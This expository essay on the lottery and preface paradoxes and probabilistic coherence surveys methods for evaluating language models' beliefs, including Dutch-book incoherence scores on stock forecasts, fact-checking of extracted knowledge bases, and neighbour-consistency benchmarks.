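The trouble comes from agglomeration, the principle that if it is reasonable to believe $p$ and reasonable to believe $q$, then it is reasonable to believe "$p$ and $q$". Applying it repeatedly leads from 100 reasonable beliefs, each that a particular lottery ticket will lose, to the belief that every ticket will lose, which has a probability of 0. Kyburg therefore rejected agglomeration. He allowed people to hold beliefs that cannot all be true together, but not to believe any single claim that cannot be true. *The Paradox of the Preface*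 (1986), a later paper with the same title as Makinson's, notes that some philosophers drew a similar conclusion from the case of the author.

### How much doubt a conflict requires

Coherence does not excuse every contradiction. Let $b_1, \dots, b_n$ be claims that can't all be true, let $p_i$ be a believer's credence in $b_i$, and call $1 - p_i$ the believer's doubt about $b_i$. If the credences are coherent, the doubts sum to at least 1:

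$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i) \ge 1.$$

To prove this, take a probability distribution over worlds that agrees with the credences, and count the false claims in each world. No world makes all $n$ claims true, so each has at least one false claim, and the average number of false claims, weighted by the probability of each world, is at least 1. This average equals the probability that $b_1$ is false, plus the probability that $b_2$ is false, and so on, which is the sum of the doubts.

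The lottery believer has a doubt of 0.01 about each of 100 claims and no doubt about the last, so these doubts add up to exactly 1. If a believer spreads the doubt evenly over $n$ claims that cannot all be true together, each credence can be at most $1 - 1/n$. That limit is 0.5 for a claim and its negation, 2/3 for the claims that Ann is older than Ben, Ben older than Cal, and Cal older than Ann, and about 0.99 for the 101 lottery claims.

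In the MaxSAT example about Ann, Ben and Cal, the model's confidence in the three claims was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Its doubts were therefore 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which sum to only 0.7. So its credences were already incoherent, whichever claim the solver rejected.

Enough doubt does not guarantee coherence. Someone who gives a credence of 0.2 to both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" has a total doubt of 1.6, but no probability distribution matches these credences, because the two must sum to 1.

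### Replies from defenders of consistency

In 1965, Makinson distinguished between the rationality of each of an author's beliefs and the rationality of the whole set, and he thought the example established only the first. He tentatively held that the set is not rational and that the author has to change it. This keeps the consistency requirement but leaves the author with nothing sensible to do. The author has no idea which statement to withdraw, and would have to ignore good evidence to withdraw the admission of error.

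Makinson later changed his position. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepts that inconsistent belief can be rational and looks for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep inconsistent beliefs. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, tries to avoid the inconsistency by indexing the author's two claims, so that the preface doesn't deny what the book asserts.

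One can also reject Kyburg's argument by denying that a probability of 0.99 is enough for belief. A careful person would then believe that ticket 37 will very probably lose, but not that it will lose. A hundred beliefs like this can all be true together. But most of what people believe from memory or from the news also has some small chance of being wrong, so they would have to stop believing it outright.

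The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an objection that is harder to answer. If it is reasonable to hold inconsistent beliefs, it is unclear why anyone should feel pressure to reject one of several plausible claims when they can't all be true. Yet philosophers often change their minds because they notice such an inconsistency. For example, these four claims can't all be true: only another justified belief can justify a belief, no chain of justification runs in a circle, every chain is finite, and some beliefs are justified.

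Kyburg might answer that an inconsistency matters more when it involves fewer claims. The bound on doubts makes that answer precise. Four incompatible claims require a total doubt of at least 1, so a coherent believer must have a credence of 0.75 or less in at least one of them. Anyone who is 90 per cent sure of each one has made a mistake. The same total doubt averages only 1/300 per statement in a book of 300 statements.

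Even with probabilities, however, people cannot always coherently allow that they may be wrong. The encyclopedia also describes a logic student who has to pick out a hundred logical truths from a list that mixes them with contradictions. The student believes each of the chosen answers, and also believes that at least one is wrong. But logical truths are true in every possible world and contradictions in none, so coherence requires a credence of 1 in each logical truth and 0 in each contradiction, which means knowing all the answers. If the student's answers are all right, the student must be certain of them and give no credence to having made a mistake.

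### Betting against incoherent credences

Probability theorists test for coherence by imagining bets. Suppose a believer's credence in a claim is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the three claims about ages would pay 2.30 for the three tickets. At most two of the claims can be true, so the tickets pay at most 2, and the buyer loses at least 0.30 whatever the ages turn out to be. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

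The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences in a finite collection of claims are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. One direction is easy to prove. If the credences agree with a probability distribution, every ticket costs what it pays on average under that distribution, so no combination of bets can profit in every world. The converse is that some combination of bets is certain to make money whenever the credences agree with no distribution.

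Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest such profit as a score for incoherence. No money changes hands, so it doesn't matter whether a language model would really accept the bets. Since only the truth or falsity of the claims affects the bets, we can treat worlds that agree on every claim as one world. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if claim $i$ is true in world $j$ and 0 if it is false, and let $t_i$ be the number of tickets on claim $i$ that the bettor buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. The score is

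$$D(p) = \max_{\sum_i |t_i| \le 1} \; \min_{j} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in world $j$, the minimum is the profit in the world where the bets do worst, and the maximum is taken over the possible bets. The total stake is limited because otherwise a bettor could increase any guaranteed profit indefinitely. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, although the number of worlds can grow very quickly with the number of claims.

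The score also equals the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent ones. The argument uses a game in which the bettor chooses the bets and an opponent then chooses the world. Nothing changes if the opponent instead chooses a probability distribution $\pi$ over worlds, because the average of several profits is never lower than the lowest of them. If $q_i$ is the probability of claim $i$ under $\pi$, the bettor's average profit is $\sum_i t_i (q_i - p_i)$.

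By a standard result in game theory, the minimax theorem, the outcome is the same if the opponent has to choose first. Once $\pi$ is fixed, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the claim where $p_i$ differs most from $q_i$, buying if the price is too low and selling if it is too high. This earns exactly the size of that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the $\pi$ that makes the largest difference as small as possible, which gives

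$$D(p) = \min_{\pi} \; \max_{i} \; |q_i - p_i|.$$

A score of 0.1 means that we can make the model's credences coherent by moving each by at most 0.1, and that no smaller limit would work. The score is 0 exactly when some probability distribution already agrees with every credence, which is de Finetti's condition for coherence.

The three claims about ages score 0.1. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each claim collects about 0.77 and pays out at most 0.67. The nearest coherent credences are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so the doubts (1 minus each credence) sum to 1. MaxSAT rejected the weakest claim, whereas this repair lowers all three credences slightly and leaves open which claim is false.

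The score depends only on the largest change, so it doesn't show how widespread the problem is. A model with this conflict about one family gets the same score as a model that has it about each of a hundred unrelated families.

### Yes-or-no answers as a special case

The solver's test is the probability test restricted to credences of 0 and 1. Suppose a model's credence is 1 in every claim it affirms and 0 in every claim it denies. If some possible world makes all these verdicts correct, we can give that world a probability of 1. The resulting distribution agrees with every credence, so the credences are coherent. Conversely, suppose some distribution agrees with the credences. At least one world has a positive probability. Every claim with credence 1 must be true in that world, and every claim with credence 0 must be false, so the model's verdicts are jointly satisfiable.

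If a model is certain that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ann, its score is 1/3. A bettor can sell it a third of a ticket on each claim at a price of 1 per ticket, collecting 1 in total and paying out at most 2/3, since at most two of the claims can be true. No bets of the same total size can guarantee a larger profit, because credences of 2/3 in each claim are coherent. A model would have those credences if it gave a probability of 1/3 to each of three rankings, listed oldest first: Ann, Ben, Cal; Ben, Cal, Ann; and Cal, Ann, Ben.

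The same reasoning gives a score of $1/n$ for being certain of all $n$ claims in any minimal conflict set. Affirming a claim and its negation scores 1/2, while certainty in all 101 claims about the lottery scores only about 0.01, although a solver would return "unsatisfiable" in both cases.

### Fourteen questions about a share price

Andrews and Sarkar tried this score on language models using forecasts of stock returns. They drew 100 stock-days, each a stock on a date between August and December 2025, and showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided these returns by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the stock usually moves in a day. On this scale, the next day's return, $z$, could be in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 up to 0, from 0 up to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges combine into 14 possible events, leaving out "none of them" and "any of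 them".

The models received each question in a separate session, without seeing their other answers, and had to state a probability to four decimal places. Across all its variations, the study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. The tester knew the logical relations between the events in advance and so did not have to translate free text into formulas.

In one unusually bad case, a model gave these probabilities:

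| Event | Model's answer | Nearest coherent value |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ is from −1 up to 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4111 |
| $z$ is from 0 up to 1 | 0.3833 | 0.3944 |
| $z$ is from −1 up to 1 | 0.8167 | 0.8056 |

The first two events can't both happen, and together they make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range. The tickets bought pay as much as the ticket sold whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps a third of the difference in price, or about 0.0111.

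The researchers ran most of their experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its average score was 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent for every dollar staked. The score reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on 6. Rounding to four decimal places can't explain scores this large, since it produces a score of at most 0.00005.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, which included much newer and more capable ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average score of 0.199, so on a typical day at least one of its probabilities was about 20 percentage points from the nearest coherent set. The researchers used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking may depend on those settings as well as on the models.

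### Coherence and accuracy in the same forecasts

The team also measured accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the score is the average of these errors across all forecasts. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

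The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while their incoherence differed by a factor of about 100. The scores were probably so close because daily stock returns are so hard to predict that even a very good forecaster can't do much better than a mediocre one. But a forecaster can give probabilities that fit together even when the market is unpredictable. The 15 models form 105 pairs. Andrews and Sarkar could tell the two models apart by coherence in 101 of these pairs, but by accuracy in only 32.

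The two rankings were nevertheless very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Part of the link is mathematical, because for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever happens. Several of the models were also trained on data from after the dates they were forecasting, so their accuracy figures might partly reflect outcomes they had already learned.

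### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Coherence looked worse when the questions had more logical connections between them. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B forecast two stocks separately and gave probabilities for 16 joint events, such as both stocks rising by at least one standard deviation. Adding the joint events to the test raised the average score by 0.0024.

Some increase was to be expected, because adding claims can raise the score but never lower it. The researchers therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four single-stock events and four joint events. In "linked" sets, the joint events covered every way one stock could end up in a particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In "dispersed" sets, the joint events belonged to different ranges, and no such sum applied. Linked sets scored 0.0010 higher on average, and 0.0021 higher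 in a similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks.

A linked set of questions has one more equation that the answers must satisfy, so it can expose disagreements that a dispersed set would miss. This gives testers a reason to choose questions whose answers constrain one another. The result doesn't necessarily mean that links between questions confuse the model, since it answered each question in a separate session.

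Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a much larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of these notes significantly increased incoherence, including remarks about having had coffee and about a phone battery being at 70 per cent. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note in which someone ignorant of forecasting guessed a probability of around 70 per cent. A remark like this would make a model incoherent if it raised every answer. Suppose the model would otherwise give 0.30 to an event and 0.70 to its negation. If the guess of 70 per cent raises the first answer to 0.34 and leaves the second unchanged, the two probabilities add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

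Adding relevant information didn't always make the model more coherent either. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but naming the company, adding a news headline, or telling it to start from those past frequencies and then apply judgement made it less coherent.

Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. When the researchers asked the same question five times, 95 per cent of the answers were identical each time, and averaging the five answers helped only a little. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, so GPT-OSS-120B could evidently give coherent probabilities when the related events were in the same prompt. All these experiments with different prompts used that one model and forecasts of stock returns, so the results might differ for other models and subjects.

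### What no further test could find

The usual way to check probabilities is with a list of rules, for example that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. A model can follow every rule on the list and still be incoherent. Suppose the model with credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the claims about ages gives their negations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Each pair adds up to 1, but the Dutch book using the three original claims still works against the model.

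Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that de Finetti's theorem removes this problem because it is an "if and only if" statement. If the linear program finds no guaranteed profit, there is a probability distribution that agrees with every answer the model gave. A perfectly coherent forecaster could then have given the same answers, so no other coherence test on them could find a fault. A solver likewise covers every possible consistency test on a set of yes-or-no answers.

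The argument covers only the answers the tester has collected. One more question might reveal a conflict, as the questions about joint events did in the stock forecasts. The tester must also know how the events are related and treat all the answers as coming from one forecaster. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

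This approach lets testers score a model's answers without knowing what happened. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, and got average scores of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 without waiting for the outcomes. Andrews also proposes using the score as a training penalty that falls to 0 when a model's answers are coherent.

### Other tests of the probability axioms

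Researchers had found incoherent probabilities in language models before. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested several families of models and found systematic violations, although their questions involved only two events at a time. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models from scratch on an artificial language that can express only an ordering, much like "older than". Fifteen simulated authors wrote the training texts for each model. Each author's beliefs were consistent, but the authors disagreed with one another to varying degrees. The trained models had incoherent credences, which became more coherent after further training on text the models had generated themselves. Betz and Richardson regarded the distance to the nearest coherent credences as the ideal measure, but used simpler checks because they were easier to compute.

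Two newer studies looked at more recent systems. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. They used 160 short problems, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked among other things whether a given label applied and whether it did not. They read Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word and from a number that it wrote in its answer. The results for 480 pairs of a statement and its negation were:

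| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Said yes to both | Said no to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, next word | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

Here "yes" means a probability above 0.5. Random variation between Jev's answers would account for a distance of only about 0.013. Qwen's two kinds of probability were off in opposite directions, so the result depends on both the model and how the tester obtains the credences.

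For a statement and its negation, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is half the distance between the sum of their probabilities and 1. This profit is 0.032 for Jev, 0.061 for Qwen's written numbers and 0.147 for its next-word probabilities. All three lie between the best and worst averages in the stock study, but the comparison is rough because the questions were very different. Jev did worse when Li and colleagues asked separately about all three labels, so checking only negations would have made it look more coherent than it was. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, which gives a guaranteed profit of about 0.047.

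Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, instead counted how often they could construct a Dutch book at all. They asked three models about future events and checked whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes added up to 1, whether equivalent claims got equal probabilities, and whether every claim was at least as probable as any claim that implied it. A film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95 per cent than one of at least 90 per cent, for example. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

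Such a count treats a discrepancy of one percentage point the same as one of fifty, so it can't be compared directly with the average discrepancies in the other two studies. But the improvement within one conversation is consistent with GPT-OSS-120B's improvement when it received all 14 questions together. Jev did not improve when Li and colleagues sent it ten related questions in a single request, and its average distance for negations stayed at 0.064.

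### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent. This forecaster avoids every Dutch book because there is a possible world where that happens, and they give it a probability of 1. A model that had memorised the real outcomes would also be perfectly coherent, and the linear program would give both a score of 0.

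On their 14 questions, a coherent forecaster can be much less accurate than an incoherent one. A dogmatic forecaster who is certain that tomorrow's return will be at least 1 on the researchers' scale gives a probability of 1 to every event that includes this range and 0 to every other event, so its answers are coherent. If the return falls in a different range, 8 of its 14 answers are completely wrong, and its Brier score for the day is $8/14 \approx 0.57$. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question has a much better Brier score of 0.25. But its probabilities for four ranges, exactly one of which will occur, add up to 2, so a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of 0.25 per unit staked, more than from Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model in the study.

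## The case for checking beliefs against the world

The dogmatic share-price forecaster passes both the solver's test and the probability test, but is no use to anyone who wants to know what the price will do. Cases like this lead some people to prefer checking beliefs against the world. If a model gives ten times the right dose of a medicine and repeats the mistake in every related answer, its answers may all be true together in some possible world, but that consistency doesn't make the dose any safer for the patient.

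Checking each claim can also make a solver unnecessary, because if every belief is true, they can all be true together. The tester then doesn't need formulas or background assumptions, and doesn't have to decide which kind of possibility matters.

### Splitting a text into claims

The most common method starts with ordinary text from a model. Suppose it writes: "Martin Luther King was born in Atlanta in 1929. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1965." The tester, usually with the help of another language model, splits this into single claims: King was born in Atlanta, King was born in 1929, King received the Nobel Peace Prize, and King received it in 1965. The tester replaces "He" with "King" so that each claim makes sense by itself, then searches for evidence on each claim and judges whether it supports the claim. King received the prize in 1964, so three of the four claims are true and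 the text scores 75 per cent. FActScore, a metric from 2023, made this procedure popular.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) introduces BeQu, a benchmark covering 10,000 people, places and other entities. The prompts are open-ended, such as "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King", so the model chooses what to claim. The benchmark then checks each statement against a collection of reference texts about that entity. Commercial models did best, but several models with openly available weights came close.

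A score based only on the share of true claims can reward a model for claiming very little. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) compared OpenAI models on 100 entities. The small GPT-5-nano made a median of 8 claims per entity, and 86.5 per cent of a sample of its claims were true. GPT-5.1 made a median of 47, of which 83.5 per cent were true. At those rates, GPT-5.1 would give about 39 true claims and 8 false ones about a typical entity, while GPT-5-nano would give 7 true claims and 1 false one. Most people would learn more from GPT-5.1, even though its score is lower.

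### Extracting a model's beliefs into a database

A second method is to record as many of a model's beliefs as possible before checking any of them. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4o-mini in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They stored its beliefs as triples, short claims made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize).

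They began by prompting the model for triples about one person, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model then picked out which of the objects were named entities, such as the university MIT, and the researchers prompted it for triples about each of those. They repeated this to a depth of ten steps from Bush. Finally, they merged relations that meant the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf". The process took 27 hours and produced a database called GPTKB. Its successors used newer models:

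| Database | Source model | Triples | Entities | Share of sampled triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 94.5% (people), 92.8% (language model) |

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported that the second database cost $14,000. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) then measured its accuracy.

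Models have probably become far more accurate, but the method behind the table's figures changed as well. The first two databases identified things by name alone, and a name can stand for several things. The claim that *Munich* came out in 2005, for example, is true of Steven Spielberg's film but makes no sense for the city. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity a description. A companion paper on the database, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that when the language model judging the triples no longer saw these descriptions, the share judged true fell from 92.8 to 80 per cent and the share judged false rose from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. The 75 per cent for GPTKB v1.5 is therefore more comparable with 80 per cent than with 94.5.

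Even at 94.5 per cent, a large database contains many mistakes. People judged 4 of the 200 sampled triples to be false. At that rate, GPTKB 2.0 would contain about 770,000 false triples, though the sample is so small that the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

An extracted set can also be compared with an existing database, which takes less work than searching the web for each claim. But databases have gaps. Of 1,000 entities sampled from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8 per cent were missing from Wikidata, a public database maintained by volunteers. Hu and colleagues confirmed on the web that 90.5 per cent of the missing entities they checked were real, so a tester who assumed the model had invented them would have been wrong about most of them.

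### Contradictions inside the extracted sets

Because these databases collect answers that a model gave separately, they should be a good place to look for beliefs that can't all be true. The first GPTKB had several entries for the river Elbe under slightly different names. Three gave its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. If these are exact lengths of the same river, the entries contradict each other.

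If Ann is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Ann, but only 8,000 of the 318,000 triples about spouses in the first GPTKB database had a matching triple in the other direction. In GPTKB v1.5, 16 per cent did. A database that contains "Ann is married to Ben" and no claim about Ben's marriage is incomplete, but everything it contains can still be true. Ghosh and colleagues describe the missing matches as an inconsistency, but they aren't a contradiction in the sense of joint satisfiability.

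Ghosh and colleagues also prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 such pairs. It named the right spouse 9 per cent of the time, gave no answer 13 per cent of the time, and otherwise made something up. The made-up answers could produce real conflicts. Suppose the model affirms that Ann's spouse is Ben, but names Cal as Ben's spouse. The two claims conflict if marriage is symmetric and nobody has more than one spouse. But someone who has remarried has had more than one, so the tester would need to know which dates the claims refer to.

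Some apparent conflicts come from how the database was built, not from the model's beliefs. GPTKB v1.5 mixed up real people and fictional characters in more than 4,000 triples about family relations. For example, it confused the wife of the title character in the musical *Hamilton* with the historical Eliza Hamilton. GPTKB 2.0 was designed to avoid such mix-ups, but when Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases where it had treated two names as the same entity, 9 were wrong. Wrongly merging two things can create a contradiction between claims that were true of each separately. Failing to merge two names for the same thing can hide a real contradiction, for example if "Elbe" and "River Elbe" were treated as different rivers.

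GPTKB 2.0 also lists 30 members of the eurozone, although there are 21. The researchers attribute the excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments. Someone checking these triples one at a time might well accept most of them and notice the problem only when they counted the members.

### Reconstructing the world that a model's answers imply

Counting the eurozone's members is a simple case of a third method, which builds a picture of the world from many outputs and compares it with reality. In the best-known example, the picture is a street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The trained models almost always proposed turns that a driver could make, so checking one turn at a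 time would have given them nearly full marks.

The researchers then looked for a street map on which all the routes a model generated would be possible. The resulting map included streets that don't exist in New York, some of which passed over other streets or ran in impossible directions. They also compared pairs of routes to the same destination. If two routes have reached the same intersection, the same continuations should be possible for both. If they have reached different intersections, at least one continuation should be possible for one route and not for the other. The models often failed these tests, and they performed badly when forced to take a detour.

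Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model on the paths of planets, and it predicted those paths well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

Distances between cities show how the method could apply to a chatbot's answers. In a straight line, Hamburg is about 255 kilometres from Berlin, Berlin is about 504 from Munich, and Hamburg is about 612 from Munich. Suppose a model gets the first two right but puts Hamburg 700 kilometres from Munich. A map could show all three distances, but it wouldn't match Germany. If the model answers 800 instead, no map could show all three, because going via Berlin would be only 759 kilometres and a detour can't be shorter than a straight line. Checking each distance separately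 gives the model two out of three in both cases, but trying to draw the map shows that the second set of answers is impossible as well as inaccurate.

The method depends on knowing what kind of structure to build. This is well understood for streets, distances and orbits, but it is much less clear what the equivalent of a street map would be for a model's beliefs about history or law.

### A thousand beliefs, 950 of them true

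Suppose a tester checks 1,000 stated beliefs and finds that 950 are true. The 950 true beliefs are consistent with each other, so any conflict must involve at least one of the 50 false ones. But the tester can't determine from the 95 per cent accuracy figure whether any of the beliefs conflict.

In one version of the example, each falsehood misstates a different person's birth year by one year, and the set contains nothing else about those people. They could all have been born a year earlier or later with everything else in the set still true, so the set is satisfiable. In another version, each falsehood denies a different one of the 950 truths. For example, the model affirms both that Paris is the capital of France and that it is not. This set contains 50 separate contradictions, and making it consistent means giving up at least 50 claims, even though its accuracy is 95 per cent, the same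 as in the first version.

More generally, let $k$ be the number of falsehoods in a belief set and $r$ the smallest number of claims that one has to give up to make it satisfiable. Giving up all the falsehoods always works, so

$$0 \le r \le k.$$

High accuracy therefore limits how much repair a set could need. It rules out conflicts altogether only when $k = 0$.

Real falsehoods probably include both kinds. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from GPTKB v1.5 that they couldn't verify as correct, and 32 of them had the wrong object, usually something closely related to the right one. One triple put the politician William McKinley in the wrong congressional district of Ohio. An error like this will often be consistent with the model's other beliefs, unless they include his correct district or the name of the person who held that seat.

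Testers usually check only a sample, which makes conflicts even harder to find. A random sample of 200 from our 1,000 beliefs is enough to estimate accuracy to within about three percentage points. But it has only about a 4 per cent chance of including both halves of a particular contradiction, so on average it would contain about 2 of the 50 contradictions in the second version. A solver run on the whole sample would miss the rest.

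Correcting all 50 falsehoods would also remove the conflicts, so someone who cares only about accuracy can argue that the conflicts don't need separate attention. But finding all 50 could take a thousand checks. Checking only a sample gives an estimate, but it reveals only the few falsehoods in that sample.

### Claims that nobody can check yet

Checking a belief against the world requires evidence. For the longest-range forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's study, that means waiting ten years. For claims about private matters or obscure people, there may be evidence that the tester can't get.

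Checking beliefs against search results can leave a large part of a belief set unresolved. In the first GPTKB, the language model that served as judge labelled 61 per cent of the sampled triples "plausible", meaning that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. The database's accuracy would be 92 per cent if all of these were true and 31 per cent if none were.

The usual reply is that the tester should report unverified claims separately and check them later. The outcomes of forecasts eventually become known, and better searching can settle some of the other claims. This is a sensible way to score a system, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to rely on a forecast.

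### When the reference sources disagree

Even when there is plenty of evidence, sources may disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mother Teresa's birth date, which is 26 August 1910 on the film database IMDb and 27 August on a website of quotations. A tester who relies on only one of these sources will mark the other's date as false.

If a tester instead accepted any claim that at least one reputable source supports, both dates would pass, and the "verified" set would contain two claims that can't both be true. A verified set is guaranteed to be satisfiable only if verification establishes truth. Support from a source doesn't establish truth, because sources contradict one another.

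Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, ElephantBench, from such disagreements. They took web pages that a standard quality filter would have thrown out, since these are more likely to contain rarely mentioned facts. They then used a language model to find pairs of pages with incompatible accounts of the same fact. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these conflicts. The researchers kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported each answer and human reviewers approved it. After they also removed duplicates, 1,094 questions remained.

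The study tested 32 models on the questions without giving them access to any documents. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4 per cent of the questions, only one account for 45.3 per cent, and a wrong answer or none for 2.4 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gave both accounts about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 44 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the answers, which might have given it an advantage, but it came only fourth among the six proprietary models.

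The best models would have scored about 98 per cent on these questions under the ordinary standard, which counts an answer as correct if it matches a verified source. About half of the answers that met this standard left out a rival account that was just as well documented.

A model can give two birth dates for Mother Teresa without contradicting itself if it attributes each date to a source. She can't have been born on both 26 August and 27 August, but it is true that IMDb gives the first date and a website of quotations gives the second. Testers can handle many disagreements in the same way, by checking claims about what each source reports. Such a check doesn't, however, establish when she was born.

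### Which claims to check

Nobody can check everything a model would affirm, so any accuracy figure depends on which claims are checked. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, whereas Ghosh and colleagues judged only 75 per cent of the triples they extracted from the model to be true. The two tests cover different topics, and picking the right option from a list is easier than producing a fact unaided. Selection also matters because benchmark writers can ask only about things that occur to them, which Ghosh and colleagues call availability bias.

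Extraction avoids some of that bias because the model supplies the topics. Hu and colleagues say that the starting point hardly affects the results because most entities are only a few steps apart, and they cite *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) as confirmation.

The results still depend on the prompts and on chance. When Hu and colleagues repeated the request for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the runs returned about 21 triples each and another 32 returned about 38. Within the first group, two runs shared on average only about two thirds of their triples, although some of the remaining triples differed only in wording. A single pass through the model therefore records only some of the beliefs it would state.

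Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of topics. In GPTKB v1.5, 75.7 per cent of the sampled claims about locations were true, but only 67.5 per cent of those about sports. A database with more geography would have looked more accurate without any change to the model. For someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, the most useful sample would probably come from the questions people ask it. Neither a random sample of triples nor a set of exam questions is a good substitute.

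### Correct answers held in isolation

A model that answers a question correctly 30 times out of 30 may still get closely related questions wrong, and it may change its correct answer under slight pressure. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) studies both problems.

In one case, researchers asked a model which city in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad originated in. It correctly answered Belfast every time. But when they asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. The first answer implies that Belfast is in the county, so the two answers can't both be true. A tester who checked only the first answer would have found nothing wrong.

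The researchers collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, 500 each from science, arts and culture, social sciences, and sports. For each fact, they used a language model to write "neighbour" questions about the correct answer. Some were about the answer's attributes, some were about consequences of the fact, and some required telling the answer apart from similar things. After automatic checks, the researchers kept a neighbour question only if at least two of three human experts approved it, which left about eight per fact on average.

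Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines how often a model answers the original question correctly, $p^*$, with how often it answers each of the $m$ neighbour questions correctly, $p_1, \dots, p_m$:

$$S = p^* \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \right)^{1/m}.$$

The researchers sampled 30 answers to each original question and 10 to each neighbour. Suppose a model always gets the original question right, and gets its four neighbours right in 10, 10, 9 and 4 of 10 attempts. The product of the four rates is 0.36, and $S$ is the fourth root of that, about 0.77. If the model never got one of the neighbours right, $S$ would be 0, however well it did on the others.

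Despite its name, this measures accuracy across a group of related questions. It requires the right answer to every question, so a model whose neighbour answers were all wrong but perfectly consistent with each other would score 0.

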